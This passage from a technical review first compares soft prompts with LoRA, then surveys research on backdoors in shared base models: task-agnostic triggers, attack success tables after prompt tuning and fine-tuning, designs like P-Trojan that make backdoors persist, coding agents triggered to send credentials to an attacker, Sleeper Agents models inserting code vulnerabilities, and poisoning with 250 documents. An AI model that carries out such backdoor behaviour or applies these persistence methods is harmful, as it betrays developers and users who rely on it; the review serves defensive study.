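In Belanec and colleagues' benchmark, prefix-tuning did even worse than prompt tuning. The datasets cover language understanding, mathematics and programming, and every method was trained for 10 epochs with a batch size of four. The memory and computation figures below are approximate because they are calculated from the cost penalties in the benchmark's results.

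| Method | Trained parameters | Average score | Peak training memory | Added operations per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt tuning, 100 vectors | 0.4 million | 50.0 | 42 GB | 1.6 trillion |
| P-tuning, 100 vectors | 53.1 million | 51.7 | 35 GB | 1.6 trillion |
| Prefix-tuning, 32 positions | 34.2 million | 45.9 | 28 GB | under 0.1 trillion |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 14.7 million | 80.1 | 28 GB | under 0.1 trillion |

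Nearly all of prefix-tuning's 34.2 million parameters belong to the temporary network that generates the prefix. The finished prefix contains about 2.1 million numbers, because it stores a key and a value, each of width 1,024, for each of 32 positions in each of 32 layers.

LoRA beat the untouched model on 24 of the 27 datasets, while prefix-tuning did so on only 7. On COPA, where the model picks the more likely cause or effect of an event, the untouched model scored 73.8, LoRA 97.8 and prefix-tuning 7.5. A working prefix shouldn't make the model that much worse, so training must have gone wrong. Belanec and colleagues found that some of the lowest scores came from models that gave the same answer every time.

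Prompt tuning beat LoRA on only three datasets, the same three on which LoRA did worse than the untuned model. It came out ahead on them because it lowered scores less than LoRA did. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the untuned model scored 79.2, prompt tuning 73.6, LoRA 69.1 and prefix tuning 37.8. The other two are programming datasets, where the differences were about a point. Belanec and colleagues suspect that training on reference answers is the wrong approach for problems that require long reasoning, and that reinforcement learning might suit such problems better.

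Prompt tuning has the highest figure in the memory column, even though it trained the fewest parameters. Belanec and colleagues noticed spikes in memory use during its first 1,000 steps and think that adding vectors to the input may have caused them. Longer inputs require more memory because training stores intermediate results for every position. Prompt tuning still needs far less memory than full fine-tuning, as Lialin and colleagues measured on T5, but it has no clear memory advantage over LoRA.

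Belanec and colleagues tested stability by repeating training with five random seeds, mostly on small datasets. P-tuning's results varied so much that they called it unusable with their settings. Most of the other methods were fairly steady, but LoRA's scores varied more than theirs on two datasets, CB and the pronoun puzzles of WSC, although its average on CB was higher.

*PrefixMemory-Tuning* also reports that prefix-tuning consistently did worse than LoRA on three classification benchmarks when both added a similar number of parameters. The paper proposes a replacement for prefix-tuning, which is a reason to emphasize that method's weaknesses, but the result agrees with the independent benchmark.

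*Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) offers a plausible reason for the gap. LoRA can directly adapt the feed-forward networks, where many researchers think models store factual knowledge, but prompts and prefixes don't. Petrov and colleagues' counting task fits this explanation, because LoRA learned the task by adapting only the feed-forward networks. Engineers can also raise LoRA's rank when they need a larger change, whereas Zhang and colleagues found that lengthening a soft prompt brings little benefit.

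Some evidence favors prefix-tuning over LoRA. *Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer using Prefix-Based Adaptation* (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on English examples and tested them in other languages. Prefix-tuning consistently beat LoRA, by up to 4 to 6%, on inference, question answering and reading comprehension. The experiment limited LoRA to rank 4 so that it had about as many parameters as the prefix. This makes the comparison fair per parameter, but LoRA users can choose a higher rank. The result may also reflect the task, since a multilingual model can already handle the other languages, and training on English is less likely to disturb that ability when the method leaves the model's weights unchanged.

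Hugging Face runs its own comparison of how well each method teaches mathematical reasoning to Llama-3.2-3B, a model without instruction training. The training data is MetaMathQA, a set of worked problems, and the test is GSM8K. The sample run in *PEFT method comparison on the MetaMathQA and GSM8K datasets* took 5,000 steps in batches of four on one consumer graphics card. Hugging Face's *Beyond LoRA* (2026) reports the following results for this test.

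| Method | Accuracy on GSM8K | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|
| Lily | 54.9% | 25.6 GB |
| LoRA with rank-stabilised scaling | 53.2% | 22.6 GB |
| Ordinary LoRA | 48.1% | 22.5 GB |
| BEFT | 32.9% | 20.2 GB |

Hugging Face's library includes more than 40 methods, among them Lily and BEFT. Rank-stabilised scaling changes only the scale of LoRA's correction, yet it raised accuracy by five points and used almost no extra memory. If one setting matters that much for LoRA, the single learning rate in Belanec and colleagues' benchmark may well have put soft prompts at a disadvantage. Hugging Face makes a similar complaint about research papers, saying that researchers tend to spend more effort tuning their own method than the ones they compare it with.

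The article gives no scores for soft prompts or full fine-tuning, so the benchmark by Belanec and colleagues is still the better guide to soft prompts. With default settings on an 8-billion-parameter decoder-only model, LoRA works and soft prompts mostly don't. It is unknown how much of the 30-point gap would remain after careful tuning, but this hardly matters to most engineers, who would rather use a method that doesn't need careful tuning.

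### What people use now

In practice, LoRA has displaced soft prompts almost completely. Hugging Face examined 20,834 model descriptions on its site that mention exactly one parameter-efficient method, and 98.4% of them mentioned LoRA. In a search of GitHub for public code that imports a method from Hugging Face's library, 71.3% of the results were for LoRA. The next two methods, with under 4% each, were LoHa and AdaLoRA, which also use low-rank matrices. These counts are rough and leave out private systems, but no plausible correction would bring soft prompts close to LoRA.

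LoRA's quality may not be the only reason for its popularity. Hugging Face points out that LoRA came early, so it has the most tutorials and the best support in other software, which brings more users. Hugging Face's library still includes prompt tuning, prefix-tuning and P-tuning, so anyone can train a soft prompt today, but running one in a production server is harder.

Parekh reports that vLLM accepted his code for soft prompts, which worked with the Bloom, Llama and Mistral model families. Version 0.9.0 of vLLM still had a request type for them, with fields for the prompt's name, location and number of vectors. By June 2026, according to Hugging Face, vLLM could load only LoRA adapters. Hugging Face now offers a tool that converts some other kinds of adapter into LoRA so that servers like vLLM can run them. In Hugging Face's test, an image adapter scored almost the same after conversion.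 There is no obvious way to convert a soft prompt into LoRA, because a soft prompt adds positions to the input, while LoRA changes the model's matrices.

A client may be able to get around the restriction by joining a soft prompt to the embeddings of the user's message and sending both to vLLM, which has an interface that accepts embeddings in place of text. In *Prompt_embeds usage in vllm openai completion api*, a user reports getting valid responses from this interface that didn't match those from the same model run locally, and asks for help finding the cause. The client also has to do work that the server would otherwise do, such as looking up embeddings.

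IBM offered prompt tuning to business customers on its watsonx platform. On 19 June 2025 it deprecated prompt tuning and announced in *What's new for watsonx as a Service* that it would soon remove the feature. The notice also covered flan-t5-xl-3b and granite-13b-instruct-v2, the only two models that customers could prompt-tune, according to IBM's *Choosing a foundation model to tune*. In January 2026 the company's *Prompt tuning* page still described the removal as upcoming. IBM also offers LoRA, but full fine-tuning isn't currently available on the platform, according to *Methods for tuning foundation models*.

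Other hosted services mostly accept only text prompts. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Vector Prompt Interfaces Should Be Exposed to Enable Customization* that providers should also accept soft prompts, because customers often can't train or redeploy a model but need to adapt it to many changing tasks. Using Llama-3-8B-Instruct and film reviews with five grades of sentiment, they compared prompt tuning with TextGrad, an automatic method for improving written prompts. As the number of labelled examples grew, the written prompts soon stopped improving, while the soft prompts kept improving across the whole range.

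This evidence comes from one task and doesn't show that customers could get the same benefit. Yang and colleagues trained their soft prompts with gradients, which customers of a hosted service don't have. Those customers would have to search for good vectors by sending queries and comparing the answers. Yang and colleagues accept that such methods generally do worse than gradient training, and they treat their own results as an upper limit on what the interface could offer.

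Serving many tasks from one frozen model has been adopted much more widely than soft prompts themselves. Apple announced in 2024 that its phones and computers would run a model of about 3 billion parameters, with small LoRA adapters that the device loads and swaps for particular features. Google had announced in 2023 that Android apps would be able to supply LoRA adapters for Gemini Nano, a model the operating system shares among apps. A phone has room for one such model but not a separate copy for every feature, so all the features depend on the same base weights.

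## Why a backdoor in the frozen model survives prompt tuning

Suppose someone planted the heron rule in the base model before the supplier downloaded it. Retraining all the weights on messages without the heron phrase might overwrite the rule by accident, but prompt tuning leaves it in place. *LMSanitator* (Wei, Meng and colleagues, 2023) therefore describes backdoors under prompt tuning as immune to catastrophic forgetting.

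### What training does to a backdoor

An approximation from Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, makes the argument more exact. Let $\mathcal{L}_b$ be a loss that is low when the model is very likely to do what the attacker wants on triggered inputs. Let $g_b$ be its gradient with respect to the weights $\theta$, and let $g_c$ be the gradient of the ordinary loss on clean training data. One training step with learning rate $\eta$ moves the weights to $\theta-\eta g_c$, and the backdoor loss becomes roughly

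$$\mathcal{L}_b(\theta-\eta g_c)\approx\mathcal{L}_b(\theta)-\eta\,g_b^{\top}g_c$$

If the two gradients point in roughly opposite directions, their dot product is negative, so the step raises the backdoor loss and weakens the backdoor. If they point in similar directions, ordinary training strengthens the backdoor. Clean data contains no triggers, so the training objective doesn't directly favor keeping or removing the backdoor, and any forgetting is a side effect.

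Prompt tuning takes no step in $\theta$, but it does take steps in the soft prompt $P$. Applied to those steps, the same approximation gives

$$\mathcal{L}_b(P-\eta p_c)\approx\mathcal{L}_b(P)-\eta\,p_b^{\top}p_c$$

where $p_b$ and $p_c$ are the gradients with respect to the prompt. A soft prompt can therefore weaken a backdoor by accident, much as a prefix in the sorting experiment of Petrov and colleagues suppressed a skill that the weights still held. So the no-forgetting argument is certain about the weights, but only experiments can show how often the planted behaviour still works in a finished system.

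### Backdoors that work on any task

The heron rule is about spam, so whoever planted it must have expected someone to build a spam filter. An attacker can plant a *task-agnostic backdoor* without knowing what the model will be used for. In classifiers built on models like BERT, the model turns a whole message into one output vector, and a small learned layer for each task turns that vector into an answer. The attacker exploits this design by tampering only with the vector.

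Write $f(x;\theta)$ for the output vector of the honest model, $\theta^*$ for the backdoored weights and $\tau(x)$ for the input $x$ with the trigger inserted. The backdoored model then has two properties:

$$f(x;\theta^*)\approx f(x;\theta)\qquad\text{and}\qquad f(\tau(x);\theta^*)\approx v$$

The backdoored model behaves like a model without the backdoor unless the text contains the trigger, in which case its output is always close to the same vector $v$, regardless of the rest of the text.

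Suppose the vectors have only two numbers and $v=(1,-1)$. The spam filter's learned layer multiplies the two numbers by 2 and −1 and adds the results, and a positive total means "legitimate". For $v$ the total is 3, so every triggered message gets through. The complaints sorter has learned the weights −1 and 3, and a negative total means "not urgent". For $v$ the total is −4, so every triggered complaint is marked not urgent. The attacker could cause both errors without knowing that either system would exist.

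The attacker also can't predict which answer $v$ will produce, because the supplier trains the final layer later. Attackers therefore usually plant several triggers with different vectors and find out afterwards which ones are useful. If each vector were equally likely to produce either of two answers, independently of the others, there would be a 98% chance that at least one of six vectors lets spam through.

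Wei and colleagues also illustrate the threat with a spam filter. The attacker publishes a model on a public site and advertises it as good at spam detection. A company downloads it and builds a filter with its own data and its own learned prompt, neither of which the attacker sees. The attacker then sends test messages to the finished filter to learn whether it is vulnerable and which trigger works. The attack takes little compute because the attacker can start from an existing open model. Altering RoBERTa-large took less than 70 minutes on one consumer graphics card.

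### Attack success on prompt-tuned classifiers

To measure the risk, Wei and colleagues applied three published attacks to two sizes each of BERT and RoBERTa, then trained classifiers for six tasks on clean data. One of the attacks comes from *Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-Based Learning Paradigm* (2022), which tested it on systems with hand-written prompts and fully retrained weights. Wei and colleagues instead froze the base model and used either P-tuning v2, which learns vectors in every layer, or what they call P-tuning, a category that includes the prompt tuning of Lester and colleagues.

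Each backdoored model had six triggers, and an attack on an input counted as a success if any of the six led to a wrong answer. The success rates therefore assume an attacker who gets six attempts at each input. The rate was above 99% in 39 of the 72 experiments. Accuracy on clean inputs was mostly within a percentage point of that of a model without a backdoor. One exception was P-tuned RoBERTa-large, whose accuracy on Yelp reviews with five grades of sentiment dropped from 60.8% to 49.9%. A customer who had a model without a backdoor for comparison would have noticed that drop.

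Wei and colleagues' experiments don't show that either P-tuning or P-tuning v2 is safer than the other. They used one attack on P-tuning and two others on P-tuning v2, because the attacks target different positions in the model's output. Success rates were above 99% in 20 of 24 experiments with P-tuning and 19 of 48 with P-tuning v2, but the success rate can depend heavily on the attack. On RTE, a small inference dataset, the two attacks on BERT-large with P-tuning v2 succeeded 11.1% and 99.4% of the time.

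Some of the P-tuned classifiers also barely worked. On BoolQ, three of the four scored about 62%, no better than always answering "yes". An attack success rate of nearly 100% on such a classifier shows that the trigger controls the output, but the classifier had little useful behaviour to disrupt.

A low overall success rate can also understate the danger. On a collection of text messages, one attack on BERT-large changed the answer for only 21.6% of messages, but the average of the rate for spam and the rate for legitimate messages was 52.4%. Most messages in the collection are legitimate, so the triggers must have worked much more often on spam, which is all a spammer cares about.

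Wei and colleagues also compared full fine-tuning with prompt tuning. They planted a task-agnostic backdoor in RoBERTa-base and adapted the model to sort news articles into four topics. As the training set grew, the attack success rate fell gradually with full fine-tuning but stayed high with prompt tuning. They present these results in a chart. In their main experiments, the same attack on the same model and dataset succeeded 98.1% of the time with P-tuning v2 and 6,000 training examples.

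In a plot of the output vectors for triggered text after training on 6,000 examples, the prompt-tuned model's vectors were still close to the planted vector, while the fine-tuned model's were far from it. The no-forgetting argument predicts this result, but the evidence comes from one attack on one model and one task.

Measurements from the other experiments are consistent with this explanation. In most of them, more than 90% of the numbers in the output vector for triggered text had the same sign as the corresponding numbers in the planted vector, compared with less than 70% for ordinary text. Where the ranges for triggered and ordinary text overlapped, the attack rarely worked. In those cases the learned vectors may have disturbed the planted response, or the backdoor may have been weak from the start.

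### Comparing five ways to adapt a backdoored model

Zhao, Gan and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, tested a less ambitious attacker, who knows the task in advance. In their main scenario, the task is to judge the sentiment of film reviews. The attacker doesn't have the victim's training data, but uses a different collection of reviews to plant a backdoor in BERT, RoBERTa or LLaMA. The trigger is a rare word, a fixed sentence or a particular sentence structure. The victim then trains the model on clean reviews in one of five ways.

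The table gives the attack success rate after the clean training.

| Model | Trigger | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Prompt tuning | P-tuning | P-tuning v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | word | 77.6% | 99.7% | 98.8% | 99.3% | 98.3% |
| BERT | sentence | 68.2% | 100% | 99.8% | 99.3% | 95.9% |
| BERT | structure | 67.9% | 79.3% | 91.3% | 88.0% | 80.8% |
| RoBERTa | word | 13.8% | 99.7% | 100% | 100% | 43.8% |
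| RoBERTa | sentence | 9.4% | 87.1% | 97.8% | 98.6% | 66.3% |
| RoBERTa | structure | 58.5% | 71.1% | 80.6% | 72.7% | 66.4% |
| LLaMA | word | 33.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% | – |
| LLaMA | sentence | 14.2% | 100% | 100% | 100% | – |
| LLaMA | structure | 47.2% | 70.9% | 95.1% | 87.0% | – |

Zhao and colleagues also report 100% for P-tuning v2 on LLaMA with the sentence trigger, but their main results don't include figures for P-tuning v2 with the other two triggers.

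Full fine-tuning has the lowest figure in every row. The difference is largest for the sentence trigger on LLaMA, where full fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor and the other methods removed none of it. On BERT, full fine-tuning helped much less, and the word trigger still worked more than three quarters of the time.

LoRA gave about as little protection as the soft prompts. Its correction could in principle cancel part of a backdoor, but training on clean data does not optimize for this. A company that switches from soft prompts to LoRA for better accuracy should therefore not expect to be safer.

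The figures for sentence structure are harder to interpret. Zhao and colleagues suggest that they are lower because some clean reviews have the same structure, so clean training includes ordinary examples of it. But rewriting a review to fit an unusual structure could also cause mistakes in a model without a backdoor. The main results include no success rate for such a model, so part of the 47% to 68% that remains after full fine-tuning may have nothing to do with the backdoor.

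### The number of trained parameters

P-tuning v2 reduced attack success on RoBERTa much more than the other methods that keep the model frozen. Across the three triggers, the attack's average success rate was 58.8% with P-tuning v2 and 90.4% with P-tuning. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, which they say happens more easily with P-tuning v2 because it trains more parameters.

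This explanation can't be literally right, because both methods freeze the base model and so leave the weights that hold the backdoor unchanged. It may instead mean that extra trained parameters give the learned vectors more ways to counteract the trigger. But several other results are evidence against a simple link between the number of parameters and attack success.

Zhao and colleagues varied the number of learned vectors in P-tuning and the width of the network that generates them. Increasing either adds trained parameters, but the backdoor's success rate stayed stable. On BERT, the average success rates for P-tuning and P-tuning v2 differed by about four points. On RoBERTa, the 32-point gap shrank to six in a second scenario, where the attacker had the victim's training data. The tuning methods had not changed, so the smaller gap must have come from the backdoor or its relation to the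 data.

The position of the learned vectors may matter more than their number of parameters. P-tuning v2 puts vectors into every layer, and Liu and colleagues found that those in the upper layers affected a classifier's answers most. Each prefix also draws some attention away from the message, including the trigger. P-tuning's vectors have to act through all the frozen layers, where the backdoor can still override their effect.

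One could test this by training the same number of vectors in only the upper or only the lower layers and comparing the success rates. One could also take a system in which the trigger no longer works, delete the learned vectors but keep the final layer, and try the trigger again. If the trigger then works, the vectors were only suppressing the backdoor.

### Full fine-tuning is not a reliable cure

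A company worried by these results may not be safe if it goes back to full fine-tuning. In the second scenario of Zhao and colleagues, the attacker had the victim's training data, as might happen if the victim outsourced the training. In that scenario, 99.7% of attacks with the sentence trigger still worked on LLaMA after full fine-tuning, compared with 14.2% in the main scenario.

Zhao and colleagues think that training is less likely to overwrite a backdoor when the data hasn't changed. The approximation above suggests why. A model that already fits the clean data has a small gradient $g_c$ on it, so further training on that data barely moves the weights. But the word trigger on LLaMA worked only 36.0% of the time in the same scenario, so this can't be the whole explanation.

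Backdoors have survived other kinds of further training too. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to insert vulnerabilities into code when a trigger was present. According to Zhan and colleagues, these backdoors persisted through reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers. In one configuration, the models inserted vulnerabilities slightly more often after this training, possibly because of noise or better coding ability.

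An attacker can also design a backdoor to survive later training. Cui, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, describe P-Trojan, an attack designed to make the gradients of the backdoor and the clean task point in similar directions, so that clean training should reinforce the backdoor. They planted the backdoor in three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, then fine-tuned the models on clean film reviews, the task that the backdoor targeted, and afterwards on mathematics and programming.

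On the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, an ordinary rare-word backdoor worked 46% of the time at release and 0% of the time after the first round. P-Trojan's success rate stayed at 100% through both rounds. Across the three models, its *persistence*, the final attack success rate divided by the initial one, was 99% to 100%. A weak backdoor can also have high persistence. Another attack on the Qwen model had 98% persistence, although it worked on only about half of the triggered inputs throughout.

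The near-perfect result for P-Trojan also depends on how the second round of training was done. Cui and colleagues mixed some clean film reviews into the training data, as developers often do to stop a model from losing an earlier skill. The table shows the results for the Qwen model with the reviews, without them, and with part of the model frozen instead.

| Second round of training | Attack success | Film reviews | Mathematics | Programming |
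|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights, no film reviews | 67% | 80.8% | 46% | 45.8% |
| All weights, film reviews mixed in | 100% | 87.8% | 41% | 46.2% |
| Part of the model frozen | 100% | 95.0% | 58.2% | 9.8% |

The model lost part of the backdoor along with part of its skill with film reviews, and the measures that protected the skill also protected the backdoor. Freezing the whole model is the extreme case of such protection. P-Trojan did have side effects, though. After training with film reviews mixed in, the backdoored model solved 41% of the mathematics problems, while a model without a backdoor solved 59% after the same training.

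### Coding agents

Cui and colleagues used small models. Zhan and colleagues tested larger ones as coding agents, which read files, run commands and edit code to fix bugs. In their scenario, an attacker supplies the model and knows what kind of agent the developer will build, but has no access to the developer's training data. The attacker can put the trigger in a file the agent will read, such as one in a code repository. When the agent reads the file, the backdoor makes the agent send secret credentials to the attacker.

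The developer trains the model in two stages, first with supervised training on 5,000 records of successfully completed tasks, then with reinforcement learning that rewards resolving software issues. Zhan and colleagues compared an ordinary backdoor with one they had strengthened before release and aligned with the gradients of clean training. Both worked on all or nearly all triggered inputs at first, and the table shows how often they worked after each stage.

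| Model size | Backdoor | After supervised training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | ordinary | 8% | 7% |
| 3 billion | prepared to persist | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | ordinary | 20% | 20% |
| 7 billion | prepared to persist | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | ordinary | 7% | 8% |
| 30 billion | prepared to persist | 37% | 36% |

Supervised training removed most of the ordinary backdoor, and reinforcement learning left the rest in place. The small changes during reinforcement learning mean little, since each figure comes from 100 test cases. A few attack success rates rose more when the trigger appeared at the earliest possible point in the agent's session, including a rise from 6% to 12% for the ordinary backdoor in the largest model. Zhan and colleagues say it is unclear whether such increases would occur again.

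A 7% success rate is still dangerous when each success gives the attacker a company's credentials. An attacker who can place the trigger in many repositories needs only one agent to act on it.

More training sometimes helped. On the 7-billion-parameter model, another 3,100 updates on the same data lowered the ordinary backdoor's success rate only from 20% to 17%. A further 3,100 updates on records the developer hadn't used before lowered it to 2%. The new records were also of failed attempts, so their novelty alone may not explain the improvement. The experiment didn't test the backdoor designed to persist.

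A backdoor can also lower a model's performance enough to be noticed, as it did in one of these agents. The original 30-billion-parameter model resolved 33.7% of the tasks in a standard benchmark, while the version with the ordinary backdoor resolved 6.7%. A developer who compared it with the official release would have known that something was wrong. The original 7-billion-parameter model resolved none of the tasks and its backdoored version resolved 4.3%, so the same comparison would have raised no suspicion.

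Zhan and colleagues also adapted P-Trojan to the 7-billion-parameter agent in an earlier version of the experiment, in which the attacker's and developer's data partly overlapped. After supervised training, P-Trojan worked 52% of the time, compared with 40% for an ordinary backdoor and 80% for their own method. P-Trojan's near-perfect persistence on small models therefore didn't carry over to this larger model and more complicated task, although combining P-Trojan with their method worked 100% of the time.

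A backdoor needs special preparation, or luck with the victim's data, to survive full fine-tuning, and even then much of it may disappear. If the victim freezes the base model, an ordinary backdoor will often work.

### A backdoor that prompt learning switches on

Adaptation can weaken a backdoor or leave it intact, but it can also activate one. In *BADBONE*, Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in image classifiers. These backdoors stay dormant until the victim applies *visual prompt learning*, the image counterpart of prompt tuning.

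In this method, the learned prompt is a border of pixels around the picture. The classifier stays frozen, and a fixed table maps its original categories to those of the new task. A model trained to recognise the thousand categories of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, can then sort satellite images by land use.

The attacker supplies the classifier and has some images similar to the victim's, but cannot influence how the victim trains the border. The model gives the wrong answer that the attacker wants only when a picture has both a learned border and the trigger. It is meant to classify pictures without a border normally, even if they contain the trigger, and it performs the victim's task normally on pictures that have a border but no trigger. With a ResNet50 model on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, the attack succeeded on 98.66% of triggered pictures. According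 to Yang and colleagues, it also works when the victim uses a different form of prompt from the one that the attacker prepared for.

Someone testing a base model before adapting it could try the exact trigger and still see nothing unusual, because the condition that activates the backdoor doesn't exist yet. The test would have to include the finished system with its learned prompt. Testing one finished system wouldn't show that the others are safe, because a backdoor aimed at the supplier's complaints sorter might never show up in the spam filter, although both use the same weights.

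The attack is narrower than a task-agnostic backdoor because the attacker has to guess the victim's task and collect similar data. The experiments involve only images, but the idea doesn't seem specific to them. In the number puzzles of Petrov and colleagues, a learned prefix selected which of several skills a frozen transformer used. A planted behaviour could be another skill that a soft prompt selects, though this is an inference rather than a result.

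### Frozen models were small, and large models weren't frozen

The direct evidence on frozen language models comes mostly from classifiers. In their main experiments, Wei and colleagues attacked no model larger than RoBERTa-large, which has 355 million parameters. Zhao and colleagues attacked LLaMA, which is larger and decoder-only, but its only task was to decide whether a film review was positive. They leave tests on much larger models to future work. The coding agents are much closer to current systems, but in those experiments the developer trained the model's weights.

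The results for classifiers may not carry over to a large frozen model that writes text or takes actions. A soft prompt might disrupt the backdoor in the coding agents more easily, because that backdoor has to produce an exact command several words long instead of changing one label. But an agent's input can run to thousands of tokens, and a soft prompt tends to receive a smaller share of attention as the input grows, so it might interfere with the backdoor even less than it does when the input is a short film review.

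A good way to start testing this would be to repeat the experiment of Zhan and colleagues with the same backdoored models frozen. One would train a soft prompt or a LoRA adapter on the same 5,000 records, then count how many of the same 100 triggered cases still make the agent send the credentials. If the no-forgetting argument holds, the share should be close to the original 100%, compared with 20% for the 7-billion-parameter model after ordinary supervised training.

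## How far a planted behaviour spreads when a base model is shared

If a backdoor in the supplier's frozen model still works with the spam filter's soft prompt, it may also work in the complaints sorter, the summariser and the products of every other firm that uses the same weights. How many systems it reaches depends partly on how it got into the base model.

### Ways into a base model

An attacker can put text on the web where a developer will collect it for training, upload an altered copy of a finished model, or supply the model in the first place. Poisoned text affects the official release and so reaches every user of the model, while an altered copy harms only the people who download it. A dishonest supplier controls the whole training process, as in the scenario Gu and colleagues describe.

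Altered copies are easy to make and publish. In 2023 Mithril Security, a French company, edited GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the Moon. It then uploaded the model to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", with one letter missing. The team that developed NeuBA, one of the attacks that Wei and colleagues tested, published two models there with six backdoors each. Both cases were demonstrations, but a criminal could have published altered models in the same way.

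People often download models from someone other than the developer. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, analysed the download history of 851,000 models on Hugging Face. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, the largest share of downloads, 16.4%, went to lmstudio-community, a group that repackages other developers' models. DeepSeek had 9.6% and Alibaba's Qwen 4.6%. Repackaging is useful because it often means compressing a model to fit on a smaller computer. But an attacker who took over such an account could reach many users without altering the original model.

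Users also have fewer chances to check training data for poisoned text themselves. Longpre and colleagues found that models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

### Poisoning a model with 250 documents

Earlier work on poisoned pre-training data assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of it, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that is 260 million tokens, which few attackers could place. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether the percentage matters.

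Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 0.6, 2, 7 and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. For each of these eight set-ups, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. They ran every combination three times, producing 72 models.

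A poisoned document started with up to 1,000 characters of a real document, followed by the trigger (the word "SUDO" in angle brackets) and 400 to 900 random tokens. The attack succeeded if the model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The team had each model continue 300 clean excerpts with and without the trigger, and compared the *perplexity* of the continuations, which is high when a text consists of improbable tokens. A rise of more than 50 meant the text was noticeably damaged.

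The attack failed with 100 documents, but 250 or 500 raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which was trained on over 20 times as much clean text.

Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset the dilution. This can't be the whole explanation, because the 0.6-billion-parameter model also needed roughly the same number of poisoned documents when trained on four times as much clean text. Perhaps clean text without the trigger does little to weaken the association. That would fit Zhan and colleagues' approximation, in which clean training erodes a backdoor only if its gradient opposes the backdoor's.

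Two further experiments suggest that the result isn't limited to gibberish. In one, the team resumed pre-training Pythia, an open 6.9-billion-parameter model, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. In the other, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests after a trigger. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. In the Llama experiment, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

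An attacker could use gibberish to disrupt a service, but it is conspicuous and wouldn't help them steal anything. Anthropic's own account of the study calls the behaviour low-stakes and says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more complex behaviours. The models received no instruction or safety training after pre-training, so the study doesn't show that the backdoor would persist in a finished assistant. On Pythia, continued training on clean text slowly weakened the language switch.

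The models in the main experiment were also trained on relatively little text, at most 40 tokens per parameter. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter. A constant number of documents might still be enough at that ratio, but assuming so would be a large extrapolation.

The attacker also has to get the documents into the training data, which Anthropic considers harder than writing them, though it is possible. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, which would affect about 0.27% of Dolma, a public training set. Because many developers collect text from the same websites, one batch of poisoned pages could end up in the training data of several base models.

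### How many models descend from one base

The most popular model families now each have tens or hundreds of thousands of published descendants. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* gives figures for mid-2025, and the analyst firm Constellation Research quotes a newer Hugging Face report for August 2026. Rai (2026), in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, reports Alibaba's own, much higher count. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, measured each family's share of new derivatives, including fine-tuned models and LoRA adapters.

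| Source | Date | Measure | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | mid-2025 | models built on the family | over 113,000 | 27,000 |
| Constellation Research, quoting Hugging Face | August 2026 | derivatives on the site | 151,448 | about 32,000 |
| Alibaba, as Rai reports | August 2026 | derivatives | over 300,000 | – |
| Lambert and Brand | February 2026 | share of new derivatives | 69% | 11% |

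The August figure for Llama follows from the statement that Qwen has 4.7 times as many derivatives. Google's models had 82,506 derivatives in the same count. Llama's share of new derivatives peaked at 44% in August 2024.

According to the August report, Qwen gained 180 to 210 derivatives a day during the first seven months of 2026, or about 40,000. That is more than the difference between the mid-2025 and August 2026 totals, so the two reports probably use different counting methods. Lambert and Brand leave out copies repackaged for local use and models with five or fewer downloads. The ranking is much more certain than any single count.

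Alibaba has published more than 460 models under the Qwen name, and a backdoor planted in one would reach only the models that descend from it. If the 151,448 derivatives were spread evenly, each Qwen model would have about 330, though the real spread is surely uneven. Someone inside Alibaba, or poisoned text that the company reused, could affect many of the Qwen models.

The figures are too low in another respect. A supplier that runs 200 soft prompts on a private server may publish nothing, and Lambert and Brand note that a large deployment can count as a single download. Some commercial products also start from another company's weights. Zhan and colleagues give the example of Composer 2, which the coding-tool company Cursor built on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. Cursor continued the pre-training, then added supervised training and reinforcement learning, and each of these steps could weaken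 an inherited backdoor.

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traces family trees among 1.86 million models and finds that related models share more traits than unrelated ones. The study considers traits such as licences and supported languages, so it isn't evidence that models pass hidden behaviour to their descendants. It also finds that the descriptions published with models get shorter from parent to descendant, which probably makes it harder to trace a fault to its source.

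### One base for 200 tasks, or 200 bases

Suppose the supplier serves 200 tasks, and each base model has an illustrative 1% chance of containing a backdoor. If all the tasks share one base, the expected number of tasks whose base contains a backdoor is $0.01\times200=2$. If each task has its own base and the risks are independent, the expected number is also 2.

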